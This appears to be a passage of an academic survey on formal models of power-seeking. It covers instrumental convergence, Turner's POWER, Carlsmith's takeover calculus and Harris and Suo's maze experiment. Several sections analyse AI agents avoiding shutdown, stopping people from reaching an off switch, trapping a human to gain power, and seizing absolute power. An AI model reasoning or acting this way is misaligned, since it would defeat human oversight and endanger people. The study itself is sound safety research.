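| Permuted interiority | (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), with the power to shift 1/12 from any outcome to any other | 67% |

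Proposition 1 states that inclusion is strictly but not absolutely convergent. In the first row, half of the agents prefer B to A, and they choose the more powerful branch because they benefit from its extra lottery. The other half prefer A to B and gain nothing from the extra lottery. They choose between the branches at random, so another quarter of all agents take the more powerful branch by chance.

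The general proof has the same structure. No agent can do worse with the larger set, because everything in the smaller one is still available. If the smaller set contains all mixtures of its own lotteries and the larger set adds another lottery, at least one utility function ranks the added lottery above everything in the smaller set. Any utility function close enough to that one does too, and regularity gives this group of functions positive probability. So some agents strictly prefer the larger set, none strictly prefer the smaller one, and ties split evenly.

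Proposition 2 states that interiority is absolutely convergent. The larger set has room on all sides of the agent's favorite lottery in the smaller set, so it also contains a lottery that moves a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that has a preference at all will prefer this new lottery. In the second row, the improvement is 1/12 of the difference in utility between the agent's best and worst outcomes.

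An agent may also accept some risk to gain power it can use. If A, B and C have utilities of 1, ½ and 0, the fixed lottery is worth 2/3 and the second row's alternative is worth 3/4. The agent would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 in 9 of ending up with C to get the more powerful position. The same agent would take no risk for the first row's extra lottery, because it would never choose that lottery.

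### Survival, information and resources

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make it useful by definition. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but thinks they explain several items on the usual list of instrumental goals.

One is survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains. A surviving agent could presumably get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have others as well, so survival ranks above destruction by inclusion.

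Tarsney admits that this requires some idealisation. An idle agent has to leave the world just as a destroyed one would. That assumption is false if people keep guarding an idle machine but forget about a dismantled one. It is also false in the eight-state world, where being at Off is itself an outcome. An agent in either room can't produce that outcome by staying still, so inclusion doesn't rank the rooms above Off.

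Free information fits the pattern better. Suppose an agent has to open one of two doors, with A behind one and B behind the other, without knowing which is which. It has an even chance of getting each. If it can look first, it can get whichever it chooses, and it can still get the even chance by ignoring what it saw. This is close to the statistician I. J. Good's well-known result that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

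Tarsney is more cautious about resources. If money, energy or computing power made an agent better at bringing about every outcome, having more of it would be a case of interiority. But he thinks that assuming any resource is so versatile is quite a large idealisation.

The larger problem is that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so one set of lotteries seldom contains another. For example, someone who gains a fortune may lose the chance to live anonymously.

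### Relabelling the outcomes

The two permuted relations let Tarsney compare sets that don't overlap. Under symmetry, swapping the labels A and B shouldn't change how much power a set of lotteries represents.

By Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent. The third row of the table is Tarsney's counterexample to anything stronger. Swapping A and B turns the fixed lottery into (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). The other branch offers both this lottery and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The latter helps only agents that prefer B to A, who would have taken that branch without it. Agents that prefer A to B still choose the fixed lottery.

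By Proposition 4, permuted interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. In the fourth row, an agent that prefers A to B loses a sixth of the difference in utility between them by giving up the fixed lottery, but gains a twelfth of the difference between its best and worst outcomes. With uniform utilities, the gain is larger than the loss for a third of these agents. All the agents that prefer B also benefit, so giving up the fixed lottery is better for two-thirds of agents overall.

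Tarsney states both propositions for any relabelling of outcomes, which is too general. The lotteries (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) over outcomes A, B and C are a counterexample. Each is a relabelling of the other, so Proposition 3 implies that they should be equally popular. But if nearly every agent values just one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one valued, about two-thirds of agents choose the first lottery because it gives B and C higher probabilities. The proof works if the relabelling only swaps outcomes in pairs, because doing the swap twice then restores the original. Turner and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of "contains a copy of", and Tarsney's example with A and B satisfies it.

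### Why there is no complete ranking

All four relations leave many pairs of subtrees unranked. No better definition could fix this, because Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that any ranking that covers every pair fails to be even weakly convergent.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, they work as follows:

- *Eliminate*: the agent rules out one outcome of its choice, and the other three have a probability of 1/3 each.
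- *Boost*: the agent raises one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

An *easy-to-please* agent gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the remaining one a utility of 0. If it eliminates the bad outcome, its expected utility is

1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1

If it boosts a good outcome instead, it gets

1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6

A *hard-to-please* agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others. Its expected utility is 1/3 if it eliminates a bad outcome and 1/2 if it boosts the good one. So it boosts the good outcome, while the first agent chooses to eliminate a bad one.

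Suppose the onlooker thinks that nearly all agents are easy to please, with any of the four outcomes equally likely to be the bad one. This belief can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions if it leaves a little probability for every other kind of agent. A random agent will then almost certainly eliminate. If the onlooker instead thinks that nearly all agents are hard to please, a random agent will almost certainly boost. So if a complete ranking places either option higher, one of these two distributions contradicts it. Ranking the options equally also fails, because weak convergence would then require agents to choose them equally often.

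Tarsney considers one natural candidate for a complete ranking, which measures an agent's average ability to bring things about. For every possible set of outcomes, it takes the highest probability with which the agent could bring about an outcome in that set, then averages these probabilities. With four outcomes there are 16 sets, counting the empty one, and both options score 31/48. The measure therefore ranks the options as equally powerful, though either kind of agent would clearly prefer one of them.

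Any agent does better by eliminating when its two middle utilities add up to more than the sum of its highest and lowest. If two outcomes are worth 1 and two are worth 0, the agent is indifferent, because both options give it 2/3. With independent uniform utilities, half of agents prefer each option. A researcher who tested the options only on that distribution could easily conclude that they were interchangeable.

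POWER can rank every state, but only once someone has chosen a distribution over reward functions. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power based on concepts alone must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. To do better than this, an observer needs to know something about where the agents' goals come from. Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms lead to the same conclusion.

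### Absolute power

At the top of the scale, the ranking no longer depends on the kind of agent choosing. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. An agent with absolute power can guarantee its favourite outcome, and no lottery can be better than that. Similarly, Turner and colleagues prove that POWER in an MDP is highest where the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there, for every bounded distribution of rewards.

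The table below compares absolute power with the other options for the two agents in the previous example. The last two columns give the largest risk of its own worst outcome that each agent would accept to try to gain absolute power.

| Agent | Eliminate | Boost | Absolute power | Risk accepted instead of eliminating | Risk accepted instead of boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 | 1 | None | 1/6 |
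| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The two agents disagree about which lesser power is better, but neither ranks anything above absolute power. How much each would risk for it depends on the power the agent already has. For example, an easy-to-please agent that can already eliminate its one bad outcome would gain nothing from absolute power.

Absolute power is an idealisation, and Tarsney thinks it may be impossible if outcomes are described in enough detail. For instance, an agent that has seized control can no longer bring about a history in which it never did. But expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty should be nearly as attractive as absolute power. Near-absolute power can still be less attractive than a lesser power that suits an agent perfectly. If the agent could give any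 outcome a probability of 97%, with 1% left for each of the others, the easy-to-please agent would get 0.99, and would rather eliminate.

Tarsney therefore thinks the convergence thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Most of them would be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or they stood to lose a lot by trying. The thesis predicts least in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking more power in such a world is usually risky, and it closes off options that some agents would value, such as a quiet private life. The structural realists treated rivals as the cause of power-seeking, whereas Tarsney thinks rivals make power-seeking harder to predict from its usefulness alone, though they might give agents other reasons for it.

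Under Tarsney's definition, more than one agent can have absolute power at once. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer, one person can be sure of getting their way only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that sought power for itself would also have reason to disempower others.

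### How hard the power is to get

The size of the prize is only part of the calculation. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, sets out the rest. He is a philosopher who writes about AI risk, and he compares an AI's best plan for seizing power, which he calls going rogue, with its best alternative. Apart from the chance of success, four things matter in this comparison:

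- *satisfaction*, or how good the alternative is by the AI's own standards;
- *ambition*, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- *inhibition*, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way;
- *failure aversion*, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie and steal, and then live on the run. Suppose she values her present life at 0.6, getting caught at 0, and the money and the life that comes with it at 1, minus 0.2 for the lying and stealing. The theft is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, which is less than 0.6, so she stays honest. If success were certain, the theft would be worth 0.8 and she would go ahead.

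A more scrupulous employee, for whom lying and stealing take off 0.5, would refuse even when certain success removes the fear of failure. But a choice of routes can get around this inhibition. If she found a way to get the money that didn't offend her scruples, it would be worth 1 to her and she would take it.

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument about AI assumes both advantages: a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily, and in a great many ways. Failure aversion then hardly matters, and the system can probably find a route that its inhibitions don't rule out. The only remaining question is whether it prefers controlling the world to its best alternative, and even a slight instrumental benefit could settle that. Without those assumptions, Thorstad's point that power can be useful without being worth a catastrophe becomes much harder to answer. Carlsmith thinks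 much of the literature neglected this, including, to some extent, his own 2021 report on power-seeking AI.

In Carlsmith's terms, Tarsney's two agents are equally ambitious, since both value absolute power at 1, but the easy-to-please agent is less willing to gamble because it is more satisfied with what it has. Tarsney's model leaves out inhibition. He acknowledges that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power, in which case no ranking could be absolutely convergent. He suggests that weaker forms of convergence might survive, because an onlooker who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to be averse to power than drawn to it. That may be right for the onlooker, but designers may deliberately train an aversion into a system. Carlsmith thinks designers with good control over a system's inhibitions could block most routes to takeover, for instance by making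 it unwilling to lie, manipulate people or hack anything.

He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent system could take over easily if AI progressed extremely fast, but he doesn't think this is obvious, because slightly weaker systems would already exist and people could use them to guard the new one. Those systems might instead cooperate with it, but each system might then get only a share of the power.

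Both arguments are mainly about whether an agent would try to gain such power. Tarsney's propositions also apply to an agent that already has it. By Proposition 1, a random agent is more likely to keep absolute power than to exchange it for a lesser position. But the propositions don't predict what the agent would do with that power, because that depends on which outcome it likes best.

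## What the results predict for an agent with no rivals left

The single-agent results give much more support to the prediction that an agent with nearly absolute power will try to keep it than to the prediction that it will try to extend it. Separating the reasons for seeking power that disappear with an agent's last rival from those that remain helps explain why.

### Which motives need a rival

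Structural realists explain competition between states by pre-emption, deterrence and relative rank, each of which requires another agent. Pre-emption means striking before an opponent does, and relative rank means standing above someone else. Deterrence means convincing a potential attacker that an attack would bring it more harm than gain, which works only if the attacker weighs the two.

A lone agent can still break down, run short of materials or have an accident, so it still has some reasons to seek power.

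| Motive | Needs a rival? | Status for a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption, deterrence, relative rank | Yes | Outside the model |
| Avoiding permanent shutdown | No | Theorem, for most reward functions, if the agent maximises average reward |
| Gathering resources | No | Theorem, if the resources are cheap and allow a better result |
| Preventing accidents | No | Derivation from the MDP model |
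| Accumulating resources at others' expense | No | Conjecture |

The value of preventing accidents is easy to work out. Suppose an agent is in its favourite state, which has a reward of 1. At each step there is a probability p that an accident sends it to Off, which has a reward of 0. The weighted average of its rewards is then

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

| Chance of an accident per step | Average reward at γ = 0.99 | Average reward at γ = 0.999 |
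|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.91 |

When γ is 0.99, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% is worth 0.41 to an agent that already has the best state on the map. A more far-sighted agent loses more from the same risk. An agent that maximises average reward gets 0 under any constant risk, however small, because it eventually ends up at Off.

An agent without rivals may still have reasons to act against people, because the formula does not distinguish people from hazards such as lightning. If the inhabitants follow a fixed rule that gives them a 1% chance per step of switching the agent off, the agent has the same reason to stop them as it would have to install a lightning conductor if lightning posed the same risk.

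Tarsney also mentions that a superintelligent agent might wipe out or enslave humanity to keep people from threatening its power later. This reason for pre-emption applies only if those people could become opponents. A singleton, by Bostrom's definition, can prevent them from becoming opponents, but it may do so through pre-emption.

### What changes when there is a second agent

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended POWER to games. A player's POWER is the highest expected reward it could get while the other players keep to their strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, their POWERs add up to at least c. The total is exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

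For example, two players each show heads or tails. One gets 1 if the coins match, and the other gets 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, the first player wins every time and has a POWER of 1. The second always loses, but it could win every time by switching to tails, so it also has a POWER of 1, and the total is 2. If both choose at random with equal odds, neither can average more than ½, so the total is 1.

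In a constant-sum game between players who make no mistakes, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. This resembles Mearsheimer's view of power, though here the players' interests are completely opposed by assumption. We can't use the result to predict how a singleton would behave, because a constant-sum game with only one player would give it the same reward whatever it did.

Harris and Suo studied a less extreme kind of conflict with two agents on a grid, which they call the human and the AI. They drew the agents' rewards independently, and each reward depended on where both agents were. The training had three steps:

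1. The human learned its best policy for each of its possible goals while the AI moved at random.
2. Harris and Suo froze the human's policies.
3. The AI learned its best policy against each frozen policy, for each of its own goals.

They then calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions. On a three-by-three grid, which has 81 such pairs, the agents' POWERs had a correlation of about −0.5, so positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. When the agents always had identical rewards, the correlation was 1. With Harris and Suo's method of mixing the two cases, the agents' POWERs stayed negatively correlated until the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2.

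Harris and Suo repeated the experiment with unrelated rewards in a maze of 31 cells. In one version the agents could pass through each other, and in the other they couldn't occupy the same cell.

| | Agents can overlap | Agents can't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When agents were banned from overlapping, short-sighted ones both had less POWER when they were next to each other, because they got in each other's way. This gave them a shared interest in keeping apart, which weakened the negative correlation. For far-sighted agents, the ban strengthened the correlation. The AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

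The experiment has two agents, but the human's policy is frozen. For the AI, the human is therefore part of the transition function, not an adversary in the sense used for MDPs. This makes the blocked corridor a single-agent result. It shows that an agent can gain POWER by trapping a person who isn't planning against it.

However, the result depends on what the agents can care about. Suppose each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could pass through each other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, so the correlation across all 961 pairs of positions would be zero. The negative figures in the first column arise because the AI may have preferences about where the human is, and the human's policy doesn't account for an AI that acts on those preferences.

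Harris and Suo say their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study. They also note that they drew rewards from a uniform distribution, whereas real rewards are sparser and often follow power laws. The choice of distribution also matters a great deal to whether a singleton would expand.

### The ceiling on POWER

Proposition 5.4, by Turner and colleagues, puts an upper limit on POWER:

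POWER(s, γ) ≤ E[highest reward of any state]

POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest reward in the environment. An agent reaches this maximum if it can go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there.

With rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the limit is easy to calculate. The chance that all n states have rewards below x is xⁿ, so the expected highest reward is

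∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

Suppose a singleton can move freely among 100 states. Its POWER is 100/101, or about 0.990. If it expands to 200 states, its POWER rises to 200/201, or about 0.995, a gain of 0.005. If an accident confines it to a single state, its POWER falls to 0.5, a loss of 0.49, which is about 99 times the gain.

These averages don't show how many reward functions favour expansion. Each of the 200 states is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so under half of all reward functions the favourite is one of the new hundred. If expanding loses no reward, the agent prefers to expand under that half and is indifferent under the rest. But the best of the original hundred is usually almost as good as the favourite, so even a small penalty for expanding reduces the number of reward functions under which the agent prefers it.

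Suppose expanding costs 0.05 at every step, perhaps for upkeep.

1. The best new state now has to beat the best old state by more than 0.05.
2. This is possible only if every old state has a reward below 0.95. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.
3. When it happens, the best new state beats the best old one by enough in slightly under half of cases.
4. Expansion is therefore worthwhile for about 0.3% of reward functions.

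The exact calculation averages over the reward y of the best new state:

∫ 100y⁹⁹(y − 0.05)¹⁰⁰ dy, from 0.05 to 1, ≈ 0.0029

Far more goals would justify giving up the same 0.05 of reward to prevent a collapse that confines the agent to one particular state. For 5% of goals, that state's reward is above 0.95, so no other state's reward can be 0.05 higher. For another 1%, its reward is lower, but none of the other 99 states has a reward that much higher. The agent should accept the collapse under these goals and prevent it under the remaining 94%.

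| What the agent gets for 0.05 per step | Share of goals for which it is worth paying |
|---|---|
| 100 states instead of 1 | 94% |
| 100 states instead of 10 | 54% |
| 100 states instead of 50 | 3.7% |
| 200 states instead of 100 | 0.3% |

With uniform rewards, the agent has a strong reason to avoid losing nearly all its options, but rarely a strong reason to avoid losing half of them.

A one-off loss of reward matters less to a patient agent. Suppose the new states lie beyond a five-step journey that gives no reward. The agent should go if γ⁵ times the best new reward is higher than the best old one, which has a probability of γ⁵⁰⁰/2. This is 0.3% when γ is 0.99, 30% when it is 0.999 and 48% when it is 0.9999. For an agent that maximises average reward, the journey makes no difference, so going is optimal for half of all goals.

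### When the ceiling disappears

The limit comes from the assumption that rewards are bounded. Exponential rewards, which have no maximum, fall outside the definition of POWER that Turner and colleagues use. But the expected reward of the best state is still finite. For exponential rewards with a mean of 1, it is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

Doubling the number of states adds about 0.69 to this sum, however many states the agent already has. In the uniform case, expansion was worthwhile for 0.3% of goals when it carried a permanent penalty of 0.05, a tenth of the mean reward. If the penalty is again a tenth of the mean, expansion is now worthwhile for about 47% of goals.

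The next table adds two distributions. In the power law, the chance of a reward above x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. In the last row, on average, one state in a thousand has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0.

| Rewards | Expected best of 100 | Gain from 200 states | Loss from falling to 1 | Loss divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 99 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 5.19 | 0.69 | 4.19 | 6 |
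| Power law | 17.7 | 7.3 | 15.7 | 2.1 |
| 1 with probability 0.001, otherwise 0 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 1.1 |

The last distribution is bounded, but with 100 states the agent gets less than a tenth of the way to the maximum reward. An upper limit on rewards therefore isn't enough to make expansion unattractive. The appeal of expansion depends on whether the agent can already reach something nearly as good as the best outcome anywhere.

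The prediction that the agent will avoid an irreversible loss of nearly everything it can do is much less sensitive to the reward distribution. If an agent can reach any of 100 states and no two have the same reward, confinement to one particular state makes it worse off for 99% of every orbit, however the rewards are spread out. This prediction is therefore firm, provided that the agent gives up little reward to avoid the loss. The prediction that it will keep expanding depends on the reward distribution as well as on how much reward it gives up to expand.

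### Goals that add up

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource model predicts much more expansion. In it, an agent takes resources from every region it is indifferent to, as long as they take few resources to acquire and would improve the result elsewhere.

The two predictions differ because additional territory adds value differently in the two models. In the calculation above, the agent can be in only one state at a time, so new states are only more places where it might settle. In the Bit Universe, the agent's score is the sum of what it achieves in every region. If each bit set to 1 is worth one unit, an agent that can set 200 bits to 1 scores twice as much as one that can set 100.

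An MDP can represent the same goal by treating each arrangement of all the bits as one state and rewarding the agent for the number of 1s, but few randomly drawn reward functions would resemble that one. If each arrangement's reward is instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, seven bits give 128 arrangements and an expected best reward of 0.992, so more bits would add almost nothing.

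A singleton that wanted as many hospitals as possible would keep building, while one that wanted the best view on Earth would soon have little to gain from more land. Someone who predicts endless expansion has to give a reason to expect goals like maximizing the number of hospitals.

Even the second agent might expand to make itself safer. If new territory cut its risk of destruction from 1% to 0.1% per step, expansion would be worth 0.41 to it when γ is 0.99. Bostrom's agent that cared only about its home planet had the same reason to expand. This reason weakens as the agent becomes safer, since cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% adds only 0.08.

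### New options, factions and finished tasks

The ceiling also assumes the agent already knows everything it could do. Turner and colleagues drop this assumption in an appendix, where they define POWER relative to the best policies the agent knows about. They remark that some policy has the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win.

In their example, an agent at a fork has an enormous number of actions, half of which lead left and half right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth.

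An agent that knew every action would have more POWER on the right, where it has three final states to choose from. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has more power on the left. With uniform rewards, a patient agent's POWER at the fork depends on what it has learned:

| What the agent knows | POWER at the fork |
|---|---|
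| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 |
| How to reach three of the five final states | 3/4 |
| How to reach all five | 5/6 |

The agent gains POWER here without acquiring territory, so a singleton with nothing left to conquer could still have reason to do research. It might also discover outcomes the modeller never listed. The expected highest reward in Proposition 5.4 covers only a fixed, finite list of states, so it can be too low if the list leaves out something the agent would value more.

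A singleton with internal factions fits the model less well. Suppose two parties alternate in charge of a world government. Policy A is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, policy B is the reverse, and policy C is worth 0.8 to both. If each government can undo what the last one did, both parties average ½, less than the 0.8 each would get from policy C.

Now suppose a government can make its policy permanent. The first party would entrench policy A and get 1 from then on, but the singleton would lose the option to change policy later. If the parties could make a binding agreement before they knew who would govern first, they would choose a permanent C, which would also remove that option.

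A single agent with a fixed goal never gains by removing its own options, because it can leave them unused. Factions within a singleton do gain by removing the singleton's options, because each wants to stop the others from using them. They therefore have a reason to act pre-emptively, even though the singleton has no outside rival.

The case for expansion is even weaker when an agent can complete its goal. Suppose each state has an even chance of being a success, worth 1, or a failure, worth 0. An agent with 100 states available almost certainly has a successful one already, so doubling the number adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to its POWER. Being reduced to a single state would still lower its POWER by ½. For half of these goals, shutdown counts as success. An agent that only had to build a hospital might be in this position once the hospital was built.

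This works only if the agent can be sure it has finished. An agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real-world tasks are partially observable. An agent with any doubt about its success could use more resources to check, like Bostrom's paperclip counter.

Designers could instead have the agent accept any plan that is good enough, as Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares aren't convinced that this would be safe, because the agent could be sure of meeting the required standard by building another powerful agent to do the job. The second agent could still have a use for power even if the first no longer did.

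### People who remain in the environment

People who can no longer oppose a singleton remain in the model as part of the transition function. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat other agents similarly, by assuming that their agent can predict the results of its actions in a region whether or not anyone else is there.

If those people can still reach an off switch, the shutdown theorem applies, but it doesn't determine how the agent would stop them from using it. Either locking the control room or persuading people to leave the switch alone would be enough.

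The value of keeping options open gives people some temporary protection. Suppose 100 long-run states include people and 100 don't, and the agent can move freely within each group. It can remove everyone at any time but can never bring them back. Leaving people in place keeps all 200 states available, so an agent that is unsure which state it will want has a reason to wait. But an MDP agent already knows its reward function. With uniform rewards, the best state for half of all goals is one without people, and an agent with such a goal gains nothing in the long run by keeping people around.

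A per-step loss of reward can shift the result in either direction. If keeping people around reduces reward by 0.05 per step, keeping them is the better choice under only about 0.3% of goals. If removing them reduces reward by 0.05 per step, because the agent loses the benefit of their work, removing them is the better choice under only about 0.3%. The calculation is the same as for expansion, with one group of states in place of the original hundred and the other in place of the new ones. With exponential rewards, both figures would be much closer to 50%.

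The single-agent results therefore don't predict, in general, that an agent will persecute people or protect them. An agent that cares where people are may gain by confining them, as the AI did in the maze. One that is indifferent to people may use their land if the gain is worth the effort.

An agent with no rivals doesn't need to impress or outcompete anyone, which removes some of its reasons for harming people. But fear of retaliation may have been a large part of what deterred it from harming them, and people without power can't retaliate. How the agent treats them then depends on what they contribute to its goal and on whether it values them for their own sake.
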